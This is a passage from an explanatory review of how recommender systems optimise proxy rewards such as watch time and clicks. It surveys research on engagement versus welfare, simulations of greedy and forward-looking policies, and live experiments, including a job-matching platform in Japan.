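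How to correct for a badly measured reward depends on the distribution of its errors. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, where pushing the measure too far is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, where it is harmful. They prove that which form applies depends on the tails of the distribution of the gap between measure and goal, and that long tails favour Goodhart's law. Watch time probably has such a tail, since a nine-hour session is more likely to mean that the viewer fell asleep than that they enjoyed it.

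*Extremal* failure happens when optimisation goes beyond the range in which the proxy worked, as when the video app searches millions of clips for the longest watch times. More data on ordinary clips would not reveal the problem.

*Causal* failure happens when the platform changes the measure directly. If viewers have to choose every clip, the number they watch is some evidence of how much they want to watch. Autoplay raises that number without making anyone want to watch more, so the number becomes worse evidence.

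*Adversarial* failure involves other people who have their own goals. Creators who learn that an app rewards clicks may write misleading titles, and the proxy then changes the catalogue itself.

### Users who keep watching against their own wishes

Engagement can mislead a platform whose only aim is to make its users happy. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models such a platform, which observes how long users stay but not how much they benefit.

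Each user has two decision-makers. After each item, an impulsive "system 1" carries the user on to the next with probability $p$. Otherwise a deliberate "system 2" decides whether to stay. System 2 also decides whether to visit at all, and its utility counts as the user's welfare. An item is worth $\bar v$ on average to system 2 while its interest lasts, and nothing afterwards. Its interest survives each item with probability $q$. Every item also takes up time that would be worth $W$ elsewhere. For a user who visits, the expected number of items $T$ and the expected utility $S$ are

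$$\mathbf{E}[T]=\frac{1}{1-q}+\frac{p}{1-p},\qquad \mathbf{E}[S]=\frac{\bar v-W}{1-q}-\frac{pW}{1-p}.$$

In both formulas, the first term covers the items the user wanted to see. The second covers the items that followed only because system 1 kept going. The table applies the formulas to four feeds, with $W=1$.

| Feed | $p$ | $q$ | $\bar v$ | Items per visit | Utility per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
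| Original | 0 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 2 | 1 |
| Better content | 0 | 0.67 | 1.67 | 3 | 2 |
| More compulsive content | 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 3 | 0 |
| More compulsive and more valuable content | 0.5 | 0.50 | 2.50 | 3 | 2 |

All three changes lengthen the visit from two items to three, so an experiment that measured only visit length could not distinguish them, even though one of them removes the whole benefit of visiting.

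The last feed also shows extremal failure. If $\bar v$ keeps rising with $p$ at the same rate, then at $p=0.8$ users see six items per visit but their utility is down to 0.2. Just above $p=0.81$ their utility becomes negative and they stop visiting. Engagement therefore climbs steadily until that point and then drops to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only $p$ increases, or when $\bar v$ rises in proportion to it, the feed with the most engagement leaves users with a utility of exactly zero, so they are no better or worse off than if they had stayed away.

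More generally, if one feed has higher engagement and another has higher utility, the more engaging feed either is more compulsive or holds the user's interest for longer with less valuable items. The second case can occur without temptation. For example, a tutorial in ten parts worth 1.2 each gives a utility of 2, while one that does the same job in two parts worth 3 each gives a utility of 4.

Maximising engagement is nearly optimal if no content is very compulsive and all items are about equally valuable. For example, if $p$ is at most 0.05, $\bar v$ is always within 0.05 of 1.5, and the best feed keeps users for three items, the paper's bound limits the loss to about 0.38.

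The proposed remedy is to find out which kind of content the platform has and rely on engagement only where it is safe. Surveys can show whether longer visits leave people happier, or how much longer people stay than they meant to. The number of users is also useful evidence, because system 2 controls the decision to visit. In one example, raising $p$ from 0.4 to 0.7 lengthens the average visit from 2.7 items to 4.3 but cuts the share of people who visit from 92% to 38%.

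Design changes such as suggested breaks can also help, though not on every feed. A break acts like an item with no value and no pull that leaves the user's interest intact. Making one in five items a break raises utility from 0.2 to about 1.9 in the feed with $p=0.8$. In the original feed, where nobody watches compulsively, the same breaks would halve utility because they only waste time.

### Clicks that hide how much people care

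Engagement can also measure welfare badly when users always choose what is best for them. Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2024) study a platform in *The Fault in Our Recommendations* that shows two items at a time, each either popular or niche. The user picks the best of the two items and an outside option. Engagement counts how often the user picks an item, while utility also depends on how good the choice was.

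Popular items have the same average value for everybody, which is 1 in the main example. A small fraction $f$ of users are fans who value niche items at $(1-f)/f$, and everyone else values them at −1. If 1% of users are fans, each fan values niche items at 99. A niche item is worth 0 averaged over all users, and the outside option is also worth 0 on average. Every value also varies randomly from one choice to the next.

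When a platform offers two popular items, users pick one of them 84.5% of the time. Identifying the 1% of users who are fans of niche items and showing them those items can raise their rate to 100% at most, so a platform that counts clicks gains little, even though each fan's utility rises by almost 100. Besbes and colleagues prove that if fans are rare enough, always showing two popular items maximises engagement.

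Their alternative, called PEAR, starts with one popular and one niche item. After every choice, it updates the probability that the user is a fan and switches to two popular items if this probability falls below its starting value. The table compares PEAR with the engagement-maximising policy as fans become very rare. A higher discount factor means a more patient platform.

| Discount factor | Change in engagement | Change in utility |
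|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10.6% | +29.3% |
| 0.9 | −1.2% | +51.1% |
| 0.99 | −0.12% | +53.4% |
| 0.999 | −0.011% | +53.7% |

A patient platform loses almost no engagement by using PEAR, but if fans are rare relative to its horizon, a platform that maximises engagement still has no reason to adopt it. The formulas imply that PEAR also gives higher engagement once the horizon exceeds roughly 60 visits if 1% of users are fans, or about 6,000 visits if 0.01% are. A longer horizon can therefore eventually bring engagement into line with welfare, because fans click a little more often when they get what they love.

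PEAR never measures utility, but it requires the distribution of utility as an input. A simpler version works without it, showing a mix for a fixed number of visits and then whichever type the user chose more often. Both versions rely on having two slots. With only one slot, trying a niche item on someone who isn't a fan would cut the chance of a click by 63% instead of 10.6%. The gain in average utility comes entirely from a tiny group with enormous valuations, so it matters less to anyone who doubts that we can compare how strongly different people value things.

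### Temptation and what users would do instead

A platform that knew the true value of every item could still do badly by recommending the most valuable ones, since people may not watch them. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, give each item an *enrichment* $u$, its real value to the user, and a *temptation* $v$, its immediate appeal. Users choose the option with the highest score

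$$\lambda u+(1-\lambda)v,$$

where a low $\lambda$ means that temptation dominates. The options always include something off the platform. The goal is to maximise the enrichment of whatever users end up doing, on or off the platform.

Suppose $\lambda=0.25$. A viewer would otherwise either scroll through another app ($u=0$, $v=5$, score 3.75) or study for an exam ($u=10$, $v=1$, score 3.25).

| Recommendation | $u$ | $v$ | Score | Enrichment if the alternative is scrolling | Enrichment if the alternative is studying |
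|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 8 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| Science show | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Cat videos | 1 | 9 | 7 | 1 | 1 |

If the viewer would otherwise scroll, the science show is the best recommendation, because the viewer would choose the other app over the documentary. The documentary is best if the viewer would otherwise study, because the viewer will ignore it and study instead. Adding cat videos to a list with the science show lowers enrichment from 5 to 1, so offering more choice can do harm.

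Anwar and colleagues prove that when the reward is enrichment, a greedy policy is optimal here over any number of rounds. In each round, this policy recommends the item with the highest expected enrichment, given what the platform knows about the alternatives. Although an item disappears once the user has consumed it, saving a good one for later gains nothing because its value is the same in every round. The theorem assumes that the platform knows everything except which alternative is currently available, and that recommendations do not affect who comes back.

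In practice, a platform has to estimate enrichment and temptation. The paper's method assumes that people give enrichment more weight when they rate an item than when they choose it. If enrichment has a weight of 0.75 in ratings and 0.25 in choices, and temptation has the remaining weight, an item with a rating score of 4 and a choice score of 6 has enrichment $u=3$ and temptation $v=7$. The platform also infers how attractive the alternatives are from how often users reject its recommendations, and uses a short survey to learn how enriching they are. The method fails if ratings reflect temptation as much as choices do.

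A recommender sometimes serves a user best by recommending nothing. Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, apply this idea to outings, where a disappointed user cannot recover the cost of the trip. One of their rules allows a suggestion only if the outing is sufficiently likely to be worth the travel. Another allows it only if the outing is not expected to be much worse than the best available alternative. Ordinary recommendations left 39.7% of their simulated travellers worse off than their own choices would have, and the second rule reduced this share to 31.3%.

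### What it costs users to steer the system

Users can try to correct a feed by ignoring what tempts them. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, calculates how far ahead they must look for this to be worthwhile. In the model, system 2 decides whether to engage with an item and system 1 decides for how long. The algorithm maximises engagement and infers a user's type from the items they engage with.

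Everyone spends longer on item A, but some users get more from item B. If these users are numerous enough, they can easily steer the algorithm to B. If they are a small minority, it shows them A until they refuse it. Refusing costs a user the reward $r_A$ now and brings $r_B$ instead of $r_A$ from then on. With a discount factor $\gamma$, this is worthwhile only if

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}>\frac{r_B}{r_B-r_A}.$$

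The left-hand side is roughly the number of recommendations over which the user plans. If A gives 4 and B gives 5, the user must plan over more than five recommendations. If A gives 4.9 instead, the user must plan over more than fifty. Users with shorter horizons keep engaging with A, so the algorithm keeps showing it. When the two items are close in value, these users lose only a little at each step, but the loss continues indefinitely.

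A disinterest button makes this easier, even if pressing it takes some effort. Users can then reveal their type and still watch some of A. If A holds users for 10 minutes with a reward of 4, B holds them for 6 minutes with a reward of 5, and the effort penalty is 0.1, the required horizon falls from 5 to 2.7. Shirali assumes that the algorithm interprets users' strategies perfectly, so a button that the platform ignores or misreads would help less.

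### Creators who adapt to the proxy

These models treat the items as fixed, but creators change what they make in response to what a platform rewards. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (2024), by Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, models creators who compete for engagement by investing in quality and in tricks such as clickbait. In equilibrium, content with more tricks also tends to have higher quality, a pattern also found in Twitter data. Making tricks harder to use can lower the average quality of what users consume. Ranking by engagement can leave users worse off than random recommendations, and it can produce less engagement than ranking by quality.

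A simple example, not taken from the paper, shows how most of this can happen. A viewer's benefit from a clip is 1 plus its quality minus its tricks, and viewers skip clips with a negative benefit. The platform ranks clips by quality plus tricks. A unit of quality costs a creator 2, and competition drives every creator to spend a budget of 6.

| Ranking | Cost of a unit of tricks | Quality | Tricks | Viewer's benefit |
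|---|---|---|---|---|
| By engagement | 1 | 1.67 | 2.67 | 0 |
| By engagement | 1.5 | 1.29 | 2.29 | 0 |
| By engagement | More than 2 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| By quality | Any | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Random | Any | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Tricks raise a clip's ranking with less effort than quality does, but viewers tolerate them only in clips that are good enough, so creators invest in both. If tricks come to require moderately more effort, making both becomes harder, and quality falls as well. Creators give up tricks only when tricks take more effort than quality. With random recommendations, creators have no reason to invest in anything, yet viewers are still better off than when clips are ranked by engagement.

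The correlation between quality and tricks can mislead a platform that checks its proxy. Creators with larger budgets would make clips with more quality and more tricks, so the most engaging clips would also be the best made. This would seem to support ranking by engagement, even though every clip would leave viewers with a benefit of zero. To evaluate the ranking, the platform would need to know what creators would make under a different one, which data from the existing catalogue cannot show.

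### When growth counts as a gain

The models of growing platforms treat observed satisfaction as welfare and count growth as a gain. If a platform measured satisfaction by watch time, the look-ahead policy of Kiyohara and colleagues would build up whichever creators hold viewers longest. Planning for population growth would then make the wrong reward more damaging.

Even when satisfaction is measured correctly, additional visits benefit users only if they replace something worse. Take items A and B again, in the case where users return more after A, and suppose each visit replaces something worth 3. Each visit to A then leaves the user worse off by 1, and each visit to B leaves the user better off by 2. Ten visits to A produce a loss of 10, while five visits to B produce a gain of 10. Every additional visit to A raises the platform's measure of welfare but makes the user worse off.

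The welfare measure of Kiyohara and colleagues also doesn't subtract what viewers give up to take part. In the earlier example of sports fans and cooks, the best fixed policy raised the cooks' welfare from 180 to 320 and lowered the fans' by 20. If the amounts that cooks give up are spread evenly from zero upwards, they offset half of the cooks' total satisfaction. The cooks then gain 70 instead of 140, and the overall gain is 50 instead of 120. The policy is still worthwhile, but if the fans lost 100 instead of 20, it would be worthwhile only by the original measure.

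How well growth indicates welfare also depends on how people arrive. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a growing number of users is a good sign because system 2 decides whether to visit. Views of clips sent by friends are weaker evidence, since those viewers may never have decided to use the platform.

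## Simulations of greedy and forward-looking policies

The examples so far used a handful of viewers and providers to make the effects easy to see. Simulations apply similar models to hundreds or thousands of users, sometimes with tastes estimated from real data. The researchers choose in advance how the simulated people respond, so a simulation can show how much a greedy policy would lose under those assumptions, but not whether real people respond that way.

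### Providers with a minimum audience

Mladenov and colleagues compared the greedy policy with a matching policy, which approximately solves the problem of choosing which providers to keep. The matching policy is given users' tastes and every provider's threshold. The first test had 50 providers, each at the centre of one topic, and about 4,500 users, who each made one request per epoch. A provider left if it got fewer than its threshold of 80 users in an epoch. The reward was minus the distance between the request and the provider, so a perfect match scored 0.

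One version spread interest evenly across topics. The other skewed it, so that niche topics had fewer but more loyal users. The table gives averages over five runs of ten epochs.

| Interests | Policy | Welfare | Providers remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skewed | Greedy | −5.68 | 34.4 |
| Skewed | Matching | −3.40 | 42.0 |
| Uniform | Greedy | −2.41 | 43.8 |
| Uniform | Matching | −1.23 | 48.0 |

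Welfare is higher under the matching policy than under the greedy policy, by 2.28 with skewed interests and 1.18 with uniform ones. As a share of the greedy policy's shortfall from 0, however, the improvement is larger with uniform interests (49%) than with skewed ones (40%).

The greedy policy loses providers even with uniform interests, probably because the threshold is strict. The 50 providers together need 4,000 of the roughly 4,500 users, so a provider with an audience 10 to 15% below average leaves.

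Mladenov and colleagues also tried a policy that picks providers at random, giving better matches a higher chance, and it did worse than the greedy policy. A few extra viewers do not help a provider who still falls short of the threshold, and those viewers get a worse match.

### Who loses from the matching policy

In a second test with skewed interests, about 900 users got four recommendations each per epoch, and a provider needed nine recommendations to stay on the platform. Each further recommendation counted for $\gamma$ times as much as the one before. "Largest loss" in the table is the most any user loses compared with a policy designed for that user alone, which keeps all the user's favourite providers on the platform.

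| $\gamma$ | Welfare, greedy | Welfare, matching | Largest loss, greedy | Largest loss, matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 13.49 | 18.02 | 10.17 | 7.24 |
| 0.51 | 23.08 | 30.44 | 17.40 | 14.19 |
| 1.0 | 48.59 | 63.62 | 36.62 | 37.89 |

The matching policy raises welfare by 31 to 34%. The greedy policy keeps only 11.8 of the 50 providers on average, while the matching policy keeps between 34 and 47. The platform gives out about 3,600 recommendations per epoch and the providers need 450 in total, so there are enough for all 50. Providers leave under the greedy policy because it gives most recommendations to a few of them.

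Most users who lose from the matching policy are among the best off. The largest individual loss is still smaller than under the greedy policy for every tested $\gamma$ up to 0.75, and only slightly larger above that. Under the greedy policy, some users lose a provider with no good substitute, which usually hurts them more than a diversion hurts anyone else.

### Film ratings and Twitter accounts

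Mladenov and colleagues repeated the comparison with tastes estimated from two real data sets. One was MovieLens, a collection of film ratings, with films as providers. The other was a 2010 record of who followed whom on Twitter, with popular accounts as providers. In both cases the matching policy kept more providers and gave users higher average utility.

The thresholds again had a large influence. The MovieLens simulation had 250 films and 1,000 users, who each got one recommendation per epoch. Each film needed ten recommendations per epoch to stay, so no policy could keep more than 100 films. The Twitter simulation had 300 accounts, 566 users and the same threshold, so no policy could keep more than 56 accounts. The MovieLens simulation was also unrealistic in having films withdraw when too few people watched them.

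The reward is also a proxy here. The MovieLens model was based only on whether people had rated a film, not how highly, so "utility" is closer to the chance that someone watches a film than to how much they enjoy it.

### Two experiments with opposite rankings

Kiyohara and colleagues ran two experiments on platforms that can grow, each with 20 viewer groups and 20 provider groups. The providers had no minimum audience, and more exposure always attracted more providers, with diminishing returns. The experiments compared the greedy policy, the look-ahead policy, mixtures of the two and uniformly random recommendation.

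The first experiment used artificial tastes. As a provider group grew, its content improved in up to 20 respects, such as humour or technical depth. The rate of improvement differed between provider groups, and viewer groups cared about different qualities. Over 200 steps, provider numbers fell under the greedy policy and rose under the look-ahead policy, which also achieved higher welfare. Even random recommendation did better than the greedy policy. It ended with more providers than the look-ahead policy but lower welfare, because it showed viewers so much content they didn't want.

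The second experiment used viewer preferences from KuaiRec, which has about 4.7 million records of 1,411 viewers and 3,326 videos. It measured utility as the time a viewer spent on a video divided by the video's length. This time the greedy policy beat random recommendation, and the look-ahead policy roughly matched the greedy one while supporting almost as many providers as random recommendation did. All the mixtures of the two policies did well. The best of the policies tested was a mixture with $\beta=0.6$, which gives the look-ahead policy slightly more weight than the greedy one, and it slightly outperformed the greedy policy.

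In the second experiment, the look-ahead policy also had to learn the response curves from noisy data, and it did about as well as when it knew them. This was a fairly easy test because the fitted curves had the same general shape as the true ones, which flattened out as they rose.

### Why random recommendation wins once and loses once

Kiyohara and colleagues attribute the difference to the population effects. In the artificial data, these effects level off at about 100 providers per group, so many groups can reach high quality if each gets some exposure. The researchers describe the situation in KuaiRec as milder.

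Random recommendation can win only if it improves the provider groups enough to make up for all the bad matches.

For example, suppose there are three provider groups and a fixed number of viewers with the same tastes. Group A always gives viewers a utility of 5, and group C always gives 1. Group B gives 2 when it has no audience and 10 once it has a third of the viewers. The greedy policy shows only A, for an average of 5. Random recommendation averages (5 + 10 + 1)/3 = 5.33, and showing only B gives 10. If B improves only to 6, random recommendation averages 4, which is below the greedy policy's 5, and showing only B is slightly better at 6. These two cases resemble the two experiments and differ only in how much B improves.

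The way Kiyohara and colleagues constructed the KuaiRec curves limits how much a group can improve. They put the videos in each group in random order. The utility of a group with 50 providers was the highest average utility that any one of its first 50 videos gave the viewer group. Larger groups are better here only because there is more to choose from. If match quality is normally distributed, the best of 50 videos is about 0.7 standard deviations better than the best of 10. Going from 100 videos to 166, the average size of a full group, adds less than 0.2. A greedy policy loses little by ignoring this kind of growth. The curves don't include any improvement in the videos themselves, for instance because creators with larger audiences can afford better equipment.

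A random policy did worse than the greedy policy in every comparison by Mladenov and colleagues that included it, but better in the first experiment of Kiyohara and colleagues. This is probably because a little exposure always helps a provider group in Kiyohara and colleagues' model, while in Mladenov and colleagues' model it helps only if the provider reaches the threshold.

### Greedy learners on more than 500 data sets

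An older set of tests concerns greedy learners, which never explore on purpose. In *A Contextual Bandit Bake-off*, Bietti, Agarwal and Langford (2018) turned more than 500 labelled data sets into bandit problems. A row might contain a document's words and its correct category. The algorithm receives the words, picks a category and learns only whether that category was correct.

RegCB, which uses margins of uncertainty and includes LinUCB as a special case, performed best overall. A greedy learner came a close second and often beat methods that explore deliberately. Bastani and colleagues cite these tests as support for their theory that varied contexts can replace exploration. They report that the greedy learner outperformed a wide range of other algorithms on more than 400 of the 524 data sets. On some data sets, however, the greedy learner explored too little, and a more cautious algorithm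 did much better.

Bietti and colleagues also varied how they coded the results, which can affect a greedy learner. Suppose its loss estimates start at zero. If a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a right answer has a loss of 0, every untried option looks perfect, so the learner tries it. If a wrong answer has a loss of 0 and a right answer has a loss of −1, every untried option looks as bad as possible. Part of a greedy learner's success can therefore come from accidental exploration caused by its starting values.

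None of these tests could have revealed a change in the population, because each row of a data set stays the same whatever the algorithm did with earlier rows. An algorithm that would have driven away half the users of a real platform still receives every remaining row. The proof for fixed populations shows that the greedy policy is optimal under these conditions once the rewards are known, so the tests measure only how quickly an algorithm learns to follow it. Bietti and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up avoids environments that change over time.

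They also mention that greedy learners never try alternatives at random, which makes their logs unsuitable for evaluating other policies later. A platform that relied on a greedy learner would find it harder to discover whether another policy would work better.

### Withholding suggestions from travellers

The 2026 simulation by Uğurel and Yabe changes the reward instead of the horizon. It models 250 residents of an artificial city who commute to work and then choose a leisure activity, such as visiting a museum or a café. Recommenders modelled on Google Maps and on popularity rankings suggest places, and residents may accept or ignore the suggestions. The recommenders learned from feedback for 59 days, and the comparison used day 60. Utility is the benefit of the activity minus the cost of getting there.

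| Recommender | Average utility | Suggestions withheld | Trips with negative utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.052 | 100% | 41.5% |
| Standard | 0.089 | 33% | 36.7% |
| Suggests only places at least 60% likely to be worth the trip | 0.231 | 62% | 24.8% |
| Suggests only places not expected to be much worse than the best alternative | 0.242 | 45% | 22.8% |
| Perfect knowledge of users' preferences | 0.377 | 41% | 17.6% |

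The two filters close about half of the gap between the standard recommender and the one with perfect knowledge (49% and 53% according to the paper's figures, though its text says two thirds). The standard recommender's advantage over having no recommender is small by comparison, and residents who chose places by maximising expected utility were on average worse off with it than without it.

Withholding more suggestions doesn't always help. If a trip must be 90% likely to be worthwhile before the recommender suggests it, the recommender never suggests anything and the benefit disappears. The filters work partly by replacing suggestions, since removing a popular place across town can move a closer one to the top of the list.

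Both filters consider only the next outing, so they are greedy policies with a better reward. Their success supports the argument that a bad proxy can do harm without any long-run effects, but it is not evidence for planning ahead. The filters also had an advantage they would lack in practice, because they estimate utility with the same formula the simulation uses, benefit minus travel cost. The ranking of the recommenders stayed the same in 34 of 35 checks with different simulation parameters, but these checks could not test whether real travellers fit the formula.

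### Realistic tastes, assumed responses

Film ratings, Twitter follows and viewing times make the tastes in these simulations more realistic. But Mladenov and colleagues chose the thresholds at which providers leave, and Kiyohara and colleagues used the same assumed population curves for KuaiRec as for their artificial data. A gain of 31 to 34% from the matching policy is therefore an estimate of how large the effect could be if providers behave as assumed. A different response could even change its direction, as on the matching platforms that Ikegami studies, where users leave after a good match. (The section on live experiments covers a simulation calibrated to a job platform.)

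Small changes in an assumed response can reverse a result. If each provider in the six-viewer example needed one viewer instead of two, nobody would leave under the greedy policy, and the subsidy would lower welfare in every period. The viewers' tastes are identical in both versions, so the platform could not determine which policy to choose from data on tastes alone, even if the data were perfect.

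## Live experiments and deployed systems

A live experiment replaces a simulation's assumed responses with real ones. The usual kind is the A/B test, in which a platform gives one random group of users a new version of its system, gives another group the old version, and compares the results. Large platforms run 10,000 to more than 100,000 such tests a year, according to *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), a paper from a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. A/B tests work well when a change affects each user separately, but they can get even the direction of the effect wrong when the change also affects who uses the platform or who supplies it.

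### Why ordinary A/B tests miss population effects

The main problem is that the treatment and control groups share the same providers. In the earlier example of an app with 100 sports fans and a changing number of cooks, showing fans 20% cooking clips raised total welfare from 680 to 800. If the app tries this on half of its users and waits until the populations settle, the extra exposure raises the number of cooking creators from six to eight (a full rollout would raise it to ten) and the number of cooks from 60 to 70. With more creators, cooks in both groups get better clips.

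| Welfare | Test group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Fans | 240 | 250 |
| Cooks | 122.5 | 122.5 |
| Total | 362.5 | 372.5 |

The test group does 2.7% worse than the control group, so the platform would reject a change that raises welfare by 18% when everybody gets it. Both groups are better off than before, when each had 340, but comparing them cannot reveal a benefit they share, however long the test runs.

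Statisticians use the term *interference* when one user's treatment affects another user's outcome. This can happen through shared training data. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) describes a field experiment in which a platform recommended more recent content to the test group. The control group started to consume more recent content too, although its algorithm had not changed, because both groups' algorithms were trained on data that included the test group's behaviour. *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (2025) points out that a small trial may also give a new algorithm too little data to learn from, and creators too little reason to adapt to it.

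Splitting creators instead of users into test groups causes a different error. *Estimating Treatment Effects under Algorithmic Interference* (2024) explains that when a platform boosts the items of half its creators, those items crowd out the rest. If each half starts with 50 of every 100 views and the boost moves 10 from one half to the other, the boosted creators get 60 views and the others get 40. The boost then appears to raise views by 50%, but boosting everyone would leave each creator's views unchanged.

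### Effects that take time

Most tests are also short. Sigerson and colleagues put the typical length at three days to three months, while platforms care about results over a quarter or a year.

Google's experiments on search advertising are an early example of measuring long-term effects. Showing more ads raises revenue today, but users who keep seeing poor ads may learn to ignore all of them. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, call this "ads blindness", and the opposite effect "ads sightedness". To isolate what users had learned, they showed two groups different ads for a while and then showed both the same ads. Any remaining difference in how often the groups clicked had to come from their earlier experience.

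*Focus on the Long-Term* found that users' learning depended on the quality of the ads they had seen or clicked, including the pages the ads led to. It also gave a model for predicting the long-term effect from early measurements. This research led Google to halve the number of ads it showed in mobile search. A policy that was greedy for revenue had therefore been showing too many ads. An ordinary experiment that splits users into groups can detect this because each user's learning stays within their own group.

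How often does a longer test reverse the result of a short one? Rarely, according to most of the participants in the workshop. The exceptions they named were changes to content quality, aggressive monetisation in games, and some pricing experiments. Two examples in Sigerson and colleagues concern quality:

- YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than in the comparison group.
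- Facebook removed some quality terms, including one against clickbait, from the ranking formula for a random group of users. These users saw about 0.4% more posts and other items after a month, but were less active overall after two years.

In both cases, a policy that was greedy for engagement would have chosen the version that lost engagement in the long run.

The claim that reversals are rare offers limited reassurance. Platforms tend to stop tests with very bad early results, so long tests are a selected group, and Sigerson and colleagues say that systematic public evidence is scarce. Most of these tests also compare users who share the same creators, so results at two weeks and two months may agree because both omit the same effect on creators.

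### Splitting the catalogue as well as the users

Su, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, dealt with shared providers by splitting both the users and the catalogue. On a short-video platform with billions of users, they gave each group the same percentage of users and videos, such as 5% of each. Users saw only their own group's videos, and all of a creator's videos usually went to the same group. The percentages had to match because 5% of users could hardly affect how videos performed across the whole catalogue.

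The control group used the ordinary system, which did not deliberately explore. The other system reserved some slots for new and little-watched videos. A video was no longer eligible for these slots once it had enough positive interactions, and Su and colleagues counted only its success after that point, so the reserved slots could not directly inflate the results.

| Positive interactions after leaving the programme | Period | Change in number of videos |
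|---|---|---|
| More than 100 | 7 days | +119.4% |
| More than 1,000 | 7 days | +58.5% |
| More than 10,000 | 3 months | +48.2% |
| More than 1 million | 3 months | +51.0% |
| More than 10 million | 3 months | +53.8% |

The gap in the seven-day counts widened over time, which Su and colleagues attribute to creators in the exploring group making more videos that found an audience. In the bandit theorems, exploration helps only by improving the system's estimates. In this experiment it also seems to have changed the supply of content, the kind of response that the models of growing platforms assume. The paper gives no further detail on how creators responded.

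A second experiment tested whether users benefit from a larger supply of videos. For four weeks, the platform hid a random share of the catalogue from each user in the test group. It measured "satisfied daily active users", the number of people whose interactions that day were satisfying, as predicted by a model of survey answers. This number fell, and the loss grew over time. It was roughly proportional to the drop in the number of videos that found an audience.

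Su and colleagues conclude that exploration improves the long-term user experience by enlarging the supply of videos. The argument is plausible but indirect, since hiding existing videos is not the exact reverse of adding new ones. They acknowledge that the benefit may level off as the supply grows. No single experiment tested every step from exploration to its effect on creators to user satisfaction.

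Su and colleagues also tested an algorithm that explores within the ranking. It draws each video's score at random from a range of plausible values, so a video with an uncertain score sometimes ranks first. Over six weeks, positive interactions with new videos rose by 1.2% to 2.6%, depending on the video's age, and the number of satisfied daily users also increased. This was an ordinary test in which both groups shared a catalogue, so a larger supply of videos cannot explain the difference between them. They suspect that users discovered new interests and liked fresh videos.

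### Saved jobs and filled jobs at Timee

On a job platform, a recommendation that helps one worker can take a shift away from another. *Designing Recommendation Exposure and Favorite Lists* (Sekiya, Otani and colleagues, 2026) therefore compared two whole regions of Japan. It is the most direct live test of a greedy recommender covered here.

Timee is Japan's largest platform for "spot work", meaning single shifts that last between an hour and a day. A firm writes a template for a job, such as washing dishes at a particular restaurant, and then posts shifts from it. Workers can save templates, and the app notifies them when a firm posts a new shift from one they saved. The first worker to apply gets the shift. Good shifts go quickly, so workers who open the app only occasionally depend on the notifications.

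Timee's recommender showed each worker the 16 templates that the worker was most likely to save. But the aim was to fill jobs, and Timee itself earns money only from completed matches. Sekiya and colleagues found three faults in this greedy system:

- **It concentrated on popular templates.** Workers have similar tastes, so the same templates kept coming up. In a simulation of the Hokkaido market, the top 10% of templates got 36.7% of all recommendations.
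- **It ignored how many workers had already saved a template.** One more subscriber hardly matters if the existing ones already fill every shift.
- **It ignored how many workers a firm needed.** Some templates produce dozens of shifts a day, while others produce none for weeks.

They compare the result to a shop that recommends attractive products that are usually out of stock. Limited capacity also made the greedy policy fail in the earlier example of Ana and Ben. Timee's system had the further problem that its reward did not depend on whether a job was available.

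### The replacement rule

The new rule, *thresholded eligibility control* (TEC), gives each template $k$ a score $p_k$ for how much exposure it needs. Suppose a firm posts $x_k^0$ places from the template in one round, $x_k^1$ of them stay unfilled, and the template gets $r_k$ recommendations. Its next score is

$$p_k'=p_k+p_k^+-\frac{r_k}{\sum_l r_l}\sum_l p_l^+,\qquad p_k^+=50\,x_k^0+125\,x_k^1 .$$

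A template with four places gains 450 points if two stay unfilled and 200 if all are filled. Recommendations use up points, so a template that needs workers but gets little exposure rises in the ranking. The total number of points stays the same.

The scores determine which templates the system may show in each slot of a worker's list. A template's threshold is the sum of its score and the scores of all templates ranked below it, divided by the total for all templates. For example, four templates with scores of 40, 30, 20 and 10 have thresholds of 1, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Each slot has a number between 0 and 1, which rises down the list and depends slightly on the worker's place in a random order. A template is eligible for a slot if its threshold is at least the slot's number.

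If each worker sees two templates, a worker in the middle of the order has slot numbers of 0.25 and 0.75. The top three templates are eligible for the first slot, and only the top one is eligible for the second. Among the eligible templates, the system still picks the one the worker is most likely to save. If the worker's list already includes every eligible template, the system reverts to the old greedy rule.

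TEC is a greedy rule with limits on exposure. It reacts to recent demand and, unlike the look-ahead policy, does not forecast future populations. Sekiya and colleagues also tried explicit quotas, but these require the system to serve workers one after another, which is too slow for a platform with over a million active users a month. With TEC, the system can compute every worker's list in parallel.

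### The calibrated simulation

Sekiya and colleagues first compared the rules in a simulation with 838 job templates and 1,000 workers, based on Timee's 2024 data from Hokkaido. They let workers' lists of saved templates build up until the market settled, then measured 50 rounds in each of 100 runs.

| Rule | Searching workers who found a job | Posted places filled |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 57.6% | 67.4% |
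| Same quota for every template | 64.2% | 75.3% |
| Quotas based on demand | 69.5% | 81.4% |
| TEC | 70.0% | 82.2% |

The standard deviation across runs was below one percentage point for every figure. Without retuning, TEC also beat the greedy rule at every other market size that Sekiya and colleagues tried.

TEC succeeded while concentrating recommendations even more than the greedy rule did, but on different templates. Under the greedy rule, templates that regularly posted shifts and those that hardly ever did got about 19 recommendations each per round. Under TEC, the regular posters got 35.8 each and the others got 2.8. The drawback was that templates with few places filled a smaller share of them than templates with many places did.

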